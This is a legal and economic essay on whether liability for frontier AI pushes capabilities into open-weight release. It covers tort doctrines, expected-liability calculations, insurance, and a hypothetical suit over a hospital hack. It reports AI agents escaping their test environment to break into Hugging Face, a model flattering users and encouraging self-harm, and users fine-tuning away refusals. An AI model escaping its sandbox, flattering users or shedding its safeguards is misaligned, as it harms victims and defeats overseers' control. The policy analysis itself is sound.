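# Open-weight release as a route around liability for frontier AI capabilities

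## What open-weight release is and who can be sued when a model does harm

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone may download, run and alter. Its weights are the billions of numbers that a computer adjusts while training the model on text, images or other data. They hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells or grants access through an app or through an interface that receives requests from other companies' software. OpenAI runs its chatbot ChatGPT on closed models, but in 2025 it also published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b.

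When a closed model injures someone, the injured person can find a defendant, because one company trained the model, runs it, and has an address and money. Open release divides those roles among people who may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. This raises the worry that making closed developers liable, or legally obliged to pay for harm, may push frontier capabilities (abilities that only the most advanced models have, here mainly those that could do harm on a large scale) into open release, where nobody pays.

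### What a releaser gives up

A developer that runs its own model sees every request and can check who its customers are, filter inputs and outputs, and close accounts. Courts can also make use of this control. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend would go back to ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge kept the account blocked and ordered the company to give his chat logs to the woman's lawyers. If the man had been running a downloaded model on his own computer, the model's developer would have had no account to block and no logs to hand over.

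The releaser also loses the ability to withdraw a faulty model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work, and their owners could keep sharing them.

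Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. A releaser may publish filters with the weights, but users can switch them off. Refusals trained into the model are harder to remove, but further training (fine-tuning) on new examples can undo them, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for that purpose. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will defeat any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the work laborious.

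The releaser has to take nearly all of its care before release. It can choose the training data, test how the model behaves after someone has tampered with it, and perhaps give a few users partial access first. Some of these measures seem to work. Researchers have reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering the training data, although one team that tried filtering on gpt-oss found it ineffective, and nobody knows whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive hacking. On the estimates that Casper and colleagues cite, open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier when they are released.

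### From releaser to victim

Suppose gpt-oss-120b starts on the usual route. OpenAI, the releaser, controlled the training, the tests, the documentation and the decision to publish. The host is Hugging Face, a company whose site stores model files and offers them for download. It decides what information about a model's origin to show on its page, which security checks to run on the files, and whether to restrict access.

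Suppose a modifier downloads the weights, trains the model to stop asking for confirmation before drastic actions, and uploads the altered copy under a pseudonym. The modifier controls that extra training and how it is described on the new page. A small bookkeeping firm, the deployer, finds the copy and builds an assistant on it. The firm chooses which data and tools the assistant can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and what the system logs. It connects the assistant to its clients' records without requiring approval for deletions. One night the assistant deletes a client's accounts. The client is the victim, who may never have heard of anyone involved except the firm and controlled nothing except, perhaps, a backup.

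*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. The releaser would answer for testing and release, the deployer for permissions, and the user for deliberate misuse. The essayist, a declared supporter of open weights, concedes that they "unbundle control" and make it harder to say who is responsible.

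This is an attractive moral starting point, but it can leave the victim without compensation, because the party with control may be unable to pay. In the bookkeeping case, the modifier did the most to make the model dangerous and is probably judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what a court could award or out of the court's reach. The deployer is within the court's reach but small. OpenAI could pay easily, but it had given up control of the copy long before. Evidence can also be a problem, as Casper and colleagues point out, because open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, in several countries, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm. With a closed model, one company is the developer and host, and often the deployer as well.

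### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Tort law lets an injured person sue for compensation. In the United States it is mostly state law, and mostly made by judges. Its default rule is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. California's version, as restated in the Legislature's *AB 316* analysis, makes everyone responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill." *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains how a court might apply this to an AI developer. The plaintiff must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. A breach of the industry's own safety standards is strong evidence of such a failure. The harm must also have been foreseeable. If a third person misused the model, many courts will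 not hold the developer liable if it could not have foreseen the misuse, but this is difficult to argue for a company that has publicly warned about that misuse.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. Courts apply the rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a town. They weigh how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much society gains from it. Courts could conceivably extend the rule to frontier AI development, but Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks this unlikely under current law if judges see AI as socially useful. He told Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence. Open-weight release adds another obstacle because the weights leave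 the developer's possession, and Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically decline to impose this kind of strict liability on the maker of a dangerous object once that has happened.

Product liability applies to those who make or sell a defective product. It mixes strict rules with others that closely resemble negligence, in proportions that vary by state, although people often describe it simply as strict. A plaintiff suing over software must first show that the software is a "product." In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues reported that courts most commonly held it was not, except when the software was inside a physical object. But in May 2025 a federal court in Florida ruled that Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters, is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app," as quoted in Morrison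 Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. This was one trial court's preliminary ruling about an app, so it does not settle how judges will classify a file of weights released on its own.

All of these rules are meant to prevent injuries as well as compensate victims. A company that expects to pay for the harm it does has a reason to take precautions, as long as they cost less than the damages it expects them to save. Under negligence, testing and safeguards reduce both the chance of an accident and the chance that a court will find the company careless. Calo says that negligence suits have already pushed companies to take more care in computer security. But the threat of damages has limits, even against a rich closed developer. No company can pay out more than it owns, so damages cannot give it enough reason to guard against a catastrophe that would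 cost more than that. And as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, someone whose bank login was stolen with a model's help may never learn that AI was involved.

### The suits closed developers now face

Closed developers already face this threat. In July 2026, AI agents (models acting on their own through software tools) that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts gpt-oss. On September 29, a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST alleges about 700 agents took part and that OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers meant to stop high-risk hacking. The suit was apparently the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for what its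 rogue systems did. OpenAI called it "completely without merit."

The conduct is easy to attribute to OpenAI, which trained the model, set the task and ran the agents. OpenAI also cannot argue that the agents caused the harm autonomously, because a California statute in force since January 2026 bars that defence for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. The statute's text appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. LASST will find it harder to prove knowledge. It relies on California's computer-crime law, which requires that someone acted "knowingly," and the new statute removes a defence but does not establish what anyone at OpenAI knew. LASST alleges actual knowledge or "willful blindness" on the part of employees or officers, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

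LASST is also not the company that the agents hacked, so it had to show an injury of its own to have a right to sue. It points to dozens of staff hours diverted to briefing people about the incident. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff," was doing nothing, for what he called structural reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST seeks a court order against further intrusions but no damages, so even a complete victory would not set a dollar amount for the harm from this one.

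The same California statute's phrase "developed, modified, or used" covers the releaser, the modifier and the deployer in the open-weight chain, though apparently not a host that only stores the file. Each of the three can still contest causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was more at fault. The releaser of an open-weight model can usually blame those who handled it afterwards, whereas OpenAI has few others to blame in the Hugging Face case.

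State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on October 14, each in their own state's courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) names Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. In these consumer-protection suits, the states allege that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults, that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing, and that the company gave life to what one state calls "cyberhacking agents." OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and is reviewing its misaligned models. Such suits can be expensive. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that in August Meta reached an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over teenagers' use of social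 media.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve private lawsuits over chatbots. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review's summary of the claims. Lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits in October and expect them to join the coordinated cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, plead both strict product liability and negligence in their *First Amended Complaint*, so they need not guess which one the court will accept. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that in April a federal judge let a suit go forward over a man who killed his mother, who was not a user, and then himself.

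A closed developer's access to users' chats can both help and hurt it in court. In the Raines' suit, OpenAI argued that the boy's full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). An open-weight developer would have no chat history to cite. But access to chats also gives plaintiffs a basis for claims. British Columbia is suing OpenAI, arguing that a warning to police about one user's chats could have prevented a school shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the shooting at Florida State University, the company argues it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. Plaintiffs could not plausibly accuse an open-weight developer of ignoring users'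 chats, because it would never have seen them.

### Switching, displacement and chilling

That last asymmetry suggests one way liability could drive capabilities into open release. To lower its own liability, a developer could publish weights instead of selling access. If this "switching" happens, the companies most exposed to lawsuits should publish more of their strongest models, and should do so soonest where the law is lenient toward publishers.

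Displacement can happen without any developer changing its decision about whether to publish weights. Liability makes closed developers slower or more restrictive, perhaps through stricter filters or withdrawn features, and users switch to open models that other organisations released for their own reasons. The dri.es essay raises a similar concern when it warns that banning a release might merely shift access to another country or channel. Evidence of displacement would be users moving to open models while the releasers' behaviour stays the same.

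Chilling means that fear of liability leads a developer not to publish weights at all, which is the opposite of what switching predicts. A company can't patch, monitor or recall a model once its weights are public, and its lawyers could conclude from these same facts that publishing is the greatest legal risk. Heavier liability would then mean fewer open releases, or later and weaker ones. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the law imposes more liability for keeping control of a dangerous model or for giving it up, and the answer may differ between a startup and a company with billions to lose. Displacement could happen alongside either. Developers also publish or withhold weights for reasons unrelated to liability, so a release that fits one of these patterns is weak evidence for it unless the timing, or the developer's own account, ties the decision to liability.

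## The same cyberattack through a closed model and an open one

Whether a developer gains by publishing a model's weights instead of keeping the model closed depends on the damages it expects to pay in each case. Economists worked out much of this comparison before AI. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) asked how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone who owns $30,000 treats an accident that costs others $100,000 like one that costs others $30,000, because paying for either would take everything.

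In Shavell's model, an injurer spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would cost others L. Society does best when the injurer minimises x + p(x)L. But an injurer whose assets y are less than L can lose at most y, so under strict liability a risk-neutral injurer minimises x + p(x)y instead. Injurers take less care the less they own, and none below some level of assets. They also have too much incentive to engage in the risky activity. Shavell's example is an electric utility worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can lose at most $100 million.

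Shavell assumes that courts reach every injurer who owes damages, which is a poor assumption for cyberattacks. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, treat escaping suit as a separate problem. A defendant who gets away half the time expects to pay half the damages, whatever their size. A defendant with few assets pays in full for small harms and hits a ceiling on large ones. Both problems fit into one formula:

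expected liability = probability of harm × probability of being held liable × the smaller of harm and assets

### One attack, three possible defendants

The figures in this example are invented. An attacker uses an AI model to shut down a payments network, causing $10 billion of harm. Before release, the model's developer could have spent $20 million on testing and on filtering the training data, which would have cut the probability of such an attack from 1% to 0.2%. That lowers the expected harm by $80 million (0.8% of $10 billion), so for society as a whole the precaution is well worth its cost. The table shows what the precaution is worth to three parties who might have to pay for the attack.

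| | Assets | Chance of being held liable | Expected liability without the precaution | Expected liability with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developer | over $10 billion | 50% | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| Releaser | over $10 billion | 10% | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Modifier | $50,000 | 5% | $25 | $5 | $20 |

Spending $20 million on the precaution reduces the closed developer's expected liability by $40 million, so it takes the precaution. The modifier, an individual who fine-tuned a published copy, could not afford the precaution and would have no financial reason to pay even $21 for an equally effective one. The releaser can pay for all the harm, but it expects only a one-in-ten chance that a court will make it do so. Spending the $20 million would reduce its expected liability by only $8 million, so it does not take the precaution. It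 would do so if its chance of being held liable rose above 25%, because a quarter of the $80 million reduction in expected harm is $20 million.

The table assumes strict liability, under which even a careful developer pays for the attacks that still happen. Under negligence, in Shavell's model, an injurer who takes due care owes nothing, so taking care saves someone with limited assets more than it would under strict liability. A developer that is certain to face judgment but could not pay the full $10 billion would take the precaution under strict liability only if it owned at least $2.5 billion. Under negligence, $2 billion would be enough.

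Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this advantage can vanish. A careless defendant escapes liability if the accident would have happened even with due care. In the example, the precaution cuts the risk from 1% to 0.2%, so one attack in five would have happened anyway. If courts could always identify those cases, the threshold under negligence would return to $2.5 billion.

### When publishing is cheaper

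Now suppose the same rich developer can choose how to release its model. If it sells access, it spends $20 million on the precaution and expects to pay $10 million in damages, or $30 million in total. If it publishes the weights without the precaution, it expects to pay only $10 million in damages. Publishing saves it $20 million, so liability causes it to switch only if closed access would earn more than publishing, but by less than $20 million. If closed access would not earn more, the developer would publish regardless of liability.

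The leading laboratories can easily afford $20 million. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes a handful of AI companies and their cloud-computing partners as together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of systems. A company that depends on selling access would hardly give up that income to avoid a $20 million liability. The liability avoided is more likely to exceed the lost income for a developer that has few paying customers, or one that profits in some other way when people use its model for free. The saving also grows with the expected harm, so more dangerous models could make open release attractive to richer companies.

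The calculation may also overstate the advantage of publishing, because it assumes that an attack is equally likely either way. A releaser can't close an attacker's account, and users can remove a published model's safeguards. If careless open release doubled the probability of an attack to 2%, the releaser's expected liability would double to $20 million, and the advantage of publishing would fall to $10 million. Even if the probability stayed at 1%, the advantage would disappear if courts held releasers liable as often as closed developers, since both choices would then cost $30 million. The case for switching therefore depends heavily on how much harder it is to win a suit against a publisher.

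### Does open release spread responsibility too thinly?

Many people may handle an open-weight model between its release and an attack. Some argue that this spreads the risk too widely for liability to deter anyone. That argument combines several problems that have different solutions.

If the modifier used a pseudonym and the attacker left no trace, the victim has nobody to sue, however rich those people are. A victim who can identify everyone involved must still prove that the model was a cause of the harm. Ramakrishnan imagines an attack on critical infrastructure in which the evidence does not settle whether the attacker could have succeeded without the model. A closed developer's logs might settle that question, but with an open model the evidence may exist only on the attacker's computer. Ramakrishnan adds that judges often, but not always, accept weaker proof of causation from a plaintiff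 who has strong evidence of carelessness.

Better evidence does little about solvency, however. If courts caught the modifier every time instead of 5% of the time, the precaution would be worth $400 to the modifier instead of $20.

The remaining problem is jurisdiction. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, points out in *The limits of liability* (2024) that a judgment against a foreign developer can be impossible to collect if the developer has few assets in the country where the injuries occurred. Strong liability in one country may also push development to others. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that even within one country, harm spread over many victims or several jurisdictions is difficult to litigate.

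The reply to this argument is that although a thousand people may alter a model, every altered copy descends from a file that one identifiable organisation chose to release, usually under its own name. The law could hold that organisation liable instead of pursuing everyone who altered the model. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states written by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, would do this. It covers harm such as 100 deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion of property damage. For five years after release, a frontier developer that publishes weights would be strictly liable for any such harm that was reasonably foreseeable, whether it came from the original model or a derived one. Hosts, deployers and small modifiers would not be liable under the bill, although other laws would still apply to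 them.

Weil thinks this kind of liability is plausible even without a new statute. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that Meta could plausibly be liable if a terrorist group built a bioweapon with a modified version of Meta's Llama 4. He does not think liability would extend to more indirect effects. If Llama helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI then rushed out a harmful system of its own, no court would hold Meta responsible. He therefore accepts that some direct regulation of open release may be warranted.

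The reply deals well with identification, and with solvency when the releaser is rich. A victim would still have to prove that a descendant of that particular model caused the harm, and a foreign releaser could still keep its assets out of reach. But liability can deter releasers even if courts sometimes fail. In the example, a releaser takes the precaution once courts succeed more than one time in four, and the law seems much more likely to achieve that against a named company than against every modifier.

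### Multiplying the damages

If courts hold a careless releaser liable only one time in ten, the law could make it pay ten times the harm each time. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan describe punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, as the typical remedy when defendants can escape suit. With a tenfold award, the precaution would save the releaser $80 million instead of $8 million, so the releaser would take it. A closed developer, held liable half the time, would pay double the harm. Both would then expect to pay for the full risk, and publishing the weights would no longer reduce liability.

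A tenfold multiplier would raise damages for the $10 billion attack to $100 billion. The releaser would take the precaution if it expected to pay 2.5 times the harm, but even that is $25 billion. A releaser worth $15 billion could compensate every victim but could not pay enough for the multiplier to change its decision. The multiplier also has no effect on the modifier, who loses $50,000 either way.

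Weil proposes a different use of punitive damages. Some catastrophes would be too large for anyone to pay for afterward, so he would charge developers after a near miss, meaning a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse. In his example, an AI system tricks and coerces 100 people into a drug trial, where each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation, so the developer would pay for the full expected loss.

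This could reach a solvent releaser, since a large company could pay $2 billion. But the near miss has to happen, and someone has to trace it to the model. If only one such deployment in ten produced a near miss that led to a judgment, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Weil concedes that the scheme fails if catastrophes are likely to come without warning. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* also acknowledges that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without making catastrophe much less likely, and proposes basing the award on how far preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one.

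American law is a further obstacle, because courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages and resist awards many times larger than the compensation. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1. He argues that state courts or legislatures could change these rules. Timing is also a problem with open weights, because a developer that has released them can pay the whole award after a near miss while the same model keeps circulating. A closed developer may respond to the near miss by withdrawing its model.

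### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make up for a defendant's lack of assets, but people with few assets have little reason to buy it. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go towards losses they would never have had to pay. A legal requirement to buy insurance overcomes this reluctance. It also gives injurers good reason to take precautions if the insurer can observe those precautions and adjust the premium. Otherwise, a fully insured injurer has no financial reason to take care.

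An insurer can inspect a closed developer's filters and logs during the policy and raise the premium if they get worse. After an open release, most precautions depend on whoever downloads the model. The insurer can still examine the training and testing done before release, but it has to predict what those users will do with the weights.

Insurance also doesn't raise a low chance of being held liable. In the example, a fairly priced policy would cost the releaser $10 million without the precaution and $2 million with it. The saving is the same $8 million as before, so the releaser still won't spend $20 million on the precaution. The modifier would need a policy costing $5 million, which someone with $50,000 couldn't buy. The requirement would therefore amount to a ban on modifying models, which would be difficult to enforce against people using pseudonyms. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset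 requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can undesirably exclude people with few assets from activities. Here they could exclude hobbyists and independent researchers whose changes do no harm.

Weil would place the insurance requirement on developers and increase the required coverage as their models gained dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy its system only if it persuaded an insurer to take the risk or raised enough capital to cover it. This would force the company to face the potential cost of an accident before one happened, and give a cautious outsider a say in whether to deploy.

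Insurance may not be available for the worst harms, though. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes failures too large for any insurer to absorb, and the institute's bill does not require insurance. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay sceptical of broad tort liability for AI, suggests that collective insurance like the nuclear industry's may be a long-term answer. But Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, note that the American nuclear scheme, set up by the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, caps liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain. A disaster could cost more than that. Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for arbitrarily capable AI. He wants developers or their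 insurers to bear the risk of the largest disasters, though they can pay only up to what they own.

### Harm larger than any firm's assets

Ramakrishnan gives an example in which that limit is decisive. A developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, with a probability of 2% if it does nothing. It can spend $10 million to cut the probability to 1%, $50 million to cut it to 0.5%, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1%. Society would want the $200 million option, which leaves $200 million of expected harm for a total cost of $400 million, whereas the $50 million option leaves $1 billion of expected harm. But even a developer that is strictly liable and certain to face judgment counts only the $5 billion it can lose. Including expected liability, the three options cost it $60 million, $75 million and $205 million respectively, so it spends only $10 million on prevention.

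Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would do better, because a developer that takes more care is more likely to keep its $5 billion. This works if a court would accept the $50 million option as reasonable care, since the developer would then choose it and owe nothing. But if the court would insist on the $200 million option, the developer would do better to spend $10 million and accept a 1% risk of ruin. So on Ramakrishnan's own figures, a negligence rule cannot make the developer buy the protection society most needs. The Future of Life Institute's bill does worse here, because it imposes strict liability for the harms most likely to exceed a developer's assets.

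Larger awards would not help, because the developer has nothing more to pay them with. Ramakrishnan warns that liability may even make matters worse, because a developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose and may take further risks to try to earn enough to survive.

### Liability before the harm

The law could instead penalise a developer for skipping a precaution, whether or not an attack follows. In the $10 billion example, skipping it saves the releaser $20 million and adds $8 million to its expected liability, for a net gain of $12 million. If inspectors caught the omission 60% of the time, any fine above $20 million would remove that gain. The fine depends on what the precaution costs, so it can deter a company that could never pay for the catastrophe. For open weights, inspection has to come before publication, while the developer can still change the model or decide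 not to release it.

This approach requires someone to know which precautions work. Weil objects that regulators must decide this earlier than a jury would, without the evidence from an accident. He also argues that no known set of rules short of a ban would make very capable AI safe. Shavell adds that a company that follows the rules pays nothing for the risk that remains. In the example, the remaining risk is a 0.2% chance of a $10 billion loss, or $20 million of expected harm, which the company can ignore when deciding whether to publish.

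Ramakrishnan still thinks rules that apply before harm occurs are necessary, partly because the threat of damages discourages developers from investigating and disclosing harms they may have caused. Those rules should require developers to investigate the risks, and give independent parties the power to check that they do. Ramakrishnan also suggests making directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had not hired outside investigators. Directors could pay for only a tiny part of the harm, but their own money would be at stake when they decided whether to release the model.

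If the only adequate precaution is not to publish at all, a fine must exceed everything the company hopes to gain from publishing, and the company's assets may again be too small to pay it. Preventing publication would then require a court order or a ban. Fines also cannot deter the modifier with $50,000 if the gain from a dangerous modification is greater than that. For people with too few assets to be deterred by fines, Shavell considers criminal punishment, above all prison. The authorities would still have to find the modifier to impose it.

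## Suing the organisation that published the weights under American tort law

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that is good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer networks. It has trained the model to refuse requests for attacks. A stranger downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model to stop refusing, and uses it to break into a hospital's network. The attack destroys scanners and interferes with drug pumps, injuring patients. Nobody finds the attacker, so the hospital sues the company.

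Apparently no court had ruled on a claim like this by early 2026. Ramakrishnan lists examples of suits over general-purpose AI models up to January of that year. All are against Character.AI, OpenAI or xAI and concern services those companies ran themselves. Predictions about the hospital's suit therefore have to draw on cases about other dangerous things.

The hospital would most likely plead negligence, which Ramakrishnan considers the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. It would have to prove that the releaser owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the injury, and that the hospital suffered a real loss. To prove causation, it would have to show that the breach made a factual difference and was connected closely enough to the injury for the law to hold the releaser responsible (proximate cause).

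Loss is easy to show here because the attack destroyed equipment. If the attack had only shut down the hospital's computers for a week and cost the hospital income, the releaser could ask the judge to dismiss the case, because negligence law covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances.

### A duty to strangers

A judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, and if there was none, the case ends before a jury hears it. The general rule favours the plaintiff, because anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care. But judges make exceptions on policy grounds, often where the harm results from someone else's misconduct. The Restatement of Torts, a summary of the common law that many judges follow, gives the example of car dealers, who have no duty to check that their customers have driving licences.

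Many victims of crime have tried to get past this obstacle. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon lists suits against the makers of ammonium nitrate, insecticides, ammunition and cold medicines, in which plaintiffs argued that the company should have foreseen what a criminal would do with its product.

The most useful precedent for the hospital is a lawsuit over the 2001 anthrax attacks. Someone mailed anthrax to recipients in Florida, New York and Washington, and Robert Stevens, who worked at a company in Boca Raton, inhaled it and died. His widow sued the federal government, alleging that the strain came from an Army laboratory in Maryland where samples had been missing since at least 1992 and security was still inadequate. The government answered that it owed no duty to a stranger and could not control an unidentified criminal.

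The Florida Supreme Court ruled for the widow on this point by four votes to one. Anstead (2008), in *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens*, wrote for the majority that a laboratory handling such materials owes the general public reasonable care to keep them from being intercepted. In Florida, anyone whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" ordinarily owes a duty of care, which grows with the risk. The court also relied on section 302B of the Restatement (Second), under which an act can be negligent because it exposes people to a third party's crime. The laboratory needed no special relationship with Stevens, because it had created the danger by choosing to work with anthrax rather than merely failing to rescue him from a danger someone else had created.

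Publishing weights is an even clearer case of creating a danger, because the releaser gives the model to everyone, whereas the laboratory allegedly let a thief get in. Anstead also stressed that potential victims can hardly protect themselves once anthrax has escaped. A hospital, by contrast, can partly protect itself by patching its software and keeping backups.

The releaser would reply that a model, unlike anthrax, has millions of harmless uses. It would cite *Port Auths. of NY and NJ v. Arcadian Corp*, a 1999 case over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The bombers had made their explosive from commercial fertiliser products, and the building's owner sued the manufacturers. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturers owed the owner no duty. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Port Authority of New York & New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp*, the products were not defective or dangerous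 in themselves when sold.

Whether a model is more like fertiliser or anthrax depends on what it can do. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to hack into databases, and finds it implausible that its developer should be liable merely for releasing it. That model resembles fertiliser, while a model that can take over a hospital's network for someone who knows nothing about hacking looks much more like anthrax. However, Ramakrishnan cites the anthrax case when discussing weights stolen from a careless developer. For published weights, he says that negligence law applies unless a court makes a policy exception, and he does not predict whether courts will.

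The dissenting judge in the anthrax case thought a laboratory's duty should extend only to people it should recognise as likely to be injured, not to the general public. Even under that narrower rule, the hospital would have a good argument if the releaser's safety report had named hospitals as likely targets.

### Reasonable care before release

If the judge finds a duty, the jury decides whether the releaser took reasonable care. The hospital's most promising complaint would be about testing. A releaser that tests a model only with its refusals in place has not tested the version the attacker used. A careful releaser would have its own staff remove the refusals, train the model further on hacking, connect it to the usual software tools and see how far it got in attacking a realistic network.

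Such a test can still underestimate the danger. Ramakrishnan notes that small amounts of fine-tuning or added software can greatly improve a model's performance, and that people may discover the most effective methods only after release. The jury would have to judge the releaser by what a careful company could have known at release, so a technique invented six months later would not prove carelessness. But a releaser that knew its tests tended to underestimate the danger should have left some margin for error.

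The hospital could also say that the company should have released the model in stages. This is especially useful against hacking because hospitals and their software suppliers can use early access to find and patch weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. In 2019 OpenAI published the smallest version of its language model GPT-2 first and held back the larger ones because it was worried about misuse. In 2026 Anthropic gave a powerful closed model to selected parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. These examples make it harder for a releaser to say that nobody in the industry stages its releases. But a staged release might not have saved this particular hospital, which might never have installed the patches.

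Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that openness in AI is a matter of degree, since a developer can open some components of a system and keep others closed. A jury might ask why the company had to publish the weights of its strongest model when it could have given researchers supervised access to them.

The company's failure to filter its training data would be a weaker ground for the hospital's claim. Filtering might remove knowledge of defence along with knowledge of attacks, and a jury would hesitate to call a company careless for keeping information that security staff need. The same failure would be a stronger ground in a suit over a bioweapon, because filtering has had some success in that area.

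The developer would defend itself by pointing to the benefits of open release. For example, outside researchers can study the model's inner workings, which they generally cannot do through a paid interface. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability largely because negligence lets courts count benefits like these, which go to people who never pay the developer. So a jury could reasonably conclude that publishing a somewhat dangerous model was justified. But these benefits would not excuse the developer for skipping a test that would have delayed them by only a few weeks.

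What counts as reasonable care is still uncertain. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in favour of open models, argues that the available guidance consists of contested frameworks and customs mainly from closed developers. But it accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government testing bodies and document why they decided to publish. The hospital's lawyers could cite this list, and a company that had taken none of these steps would have trouble persuading a jury that they were too much to ask, since an advocate of open release finds few compelling objections to them.

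Ramakrishnan would also make breach easier to prove in some cases. He would let the jury infer carelessness solely from the fact that a model clearly malfunctioned, or did something that would be a crime if a person did it. This would do little for the hospital, because the attacker had trained the model to behave that way, which makes its behaviour weak evidence of how careful the releaser was.

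### Would another model have served the attacker as well?

The hospital must next show that the company's carelessness made a difference, not only that the attacker used the model. If the company was careless in failing to test the model with its refusals removed, the hospital has to show that a proper test would have changed something, for instance by leading the company to delay the release or withhold the weights. The company's own documents might contain evidence of this. If its safety policy ruled out publishing a model that could break into a defended network, and a proper test would have shown that this one could, the hospital has a good case.

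The releaser's best defence may be that the attacker could have downloaded a rival's model instead. Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024) propose a similar comparison as a test for policy in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, a submission to the US government from a group that supports open technology. They would ask how much risk an open model adds, given what people can already do with closed models and other technology. This comparison could defeat the hospital's claim. If an equally capable model was already available and its safeguards were as easy to remove, the attack would probably have happened anyway.

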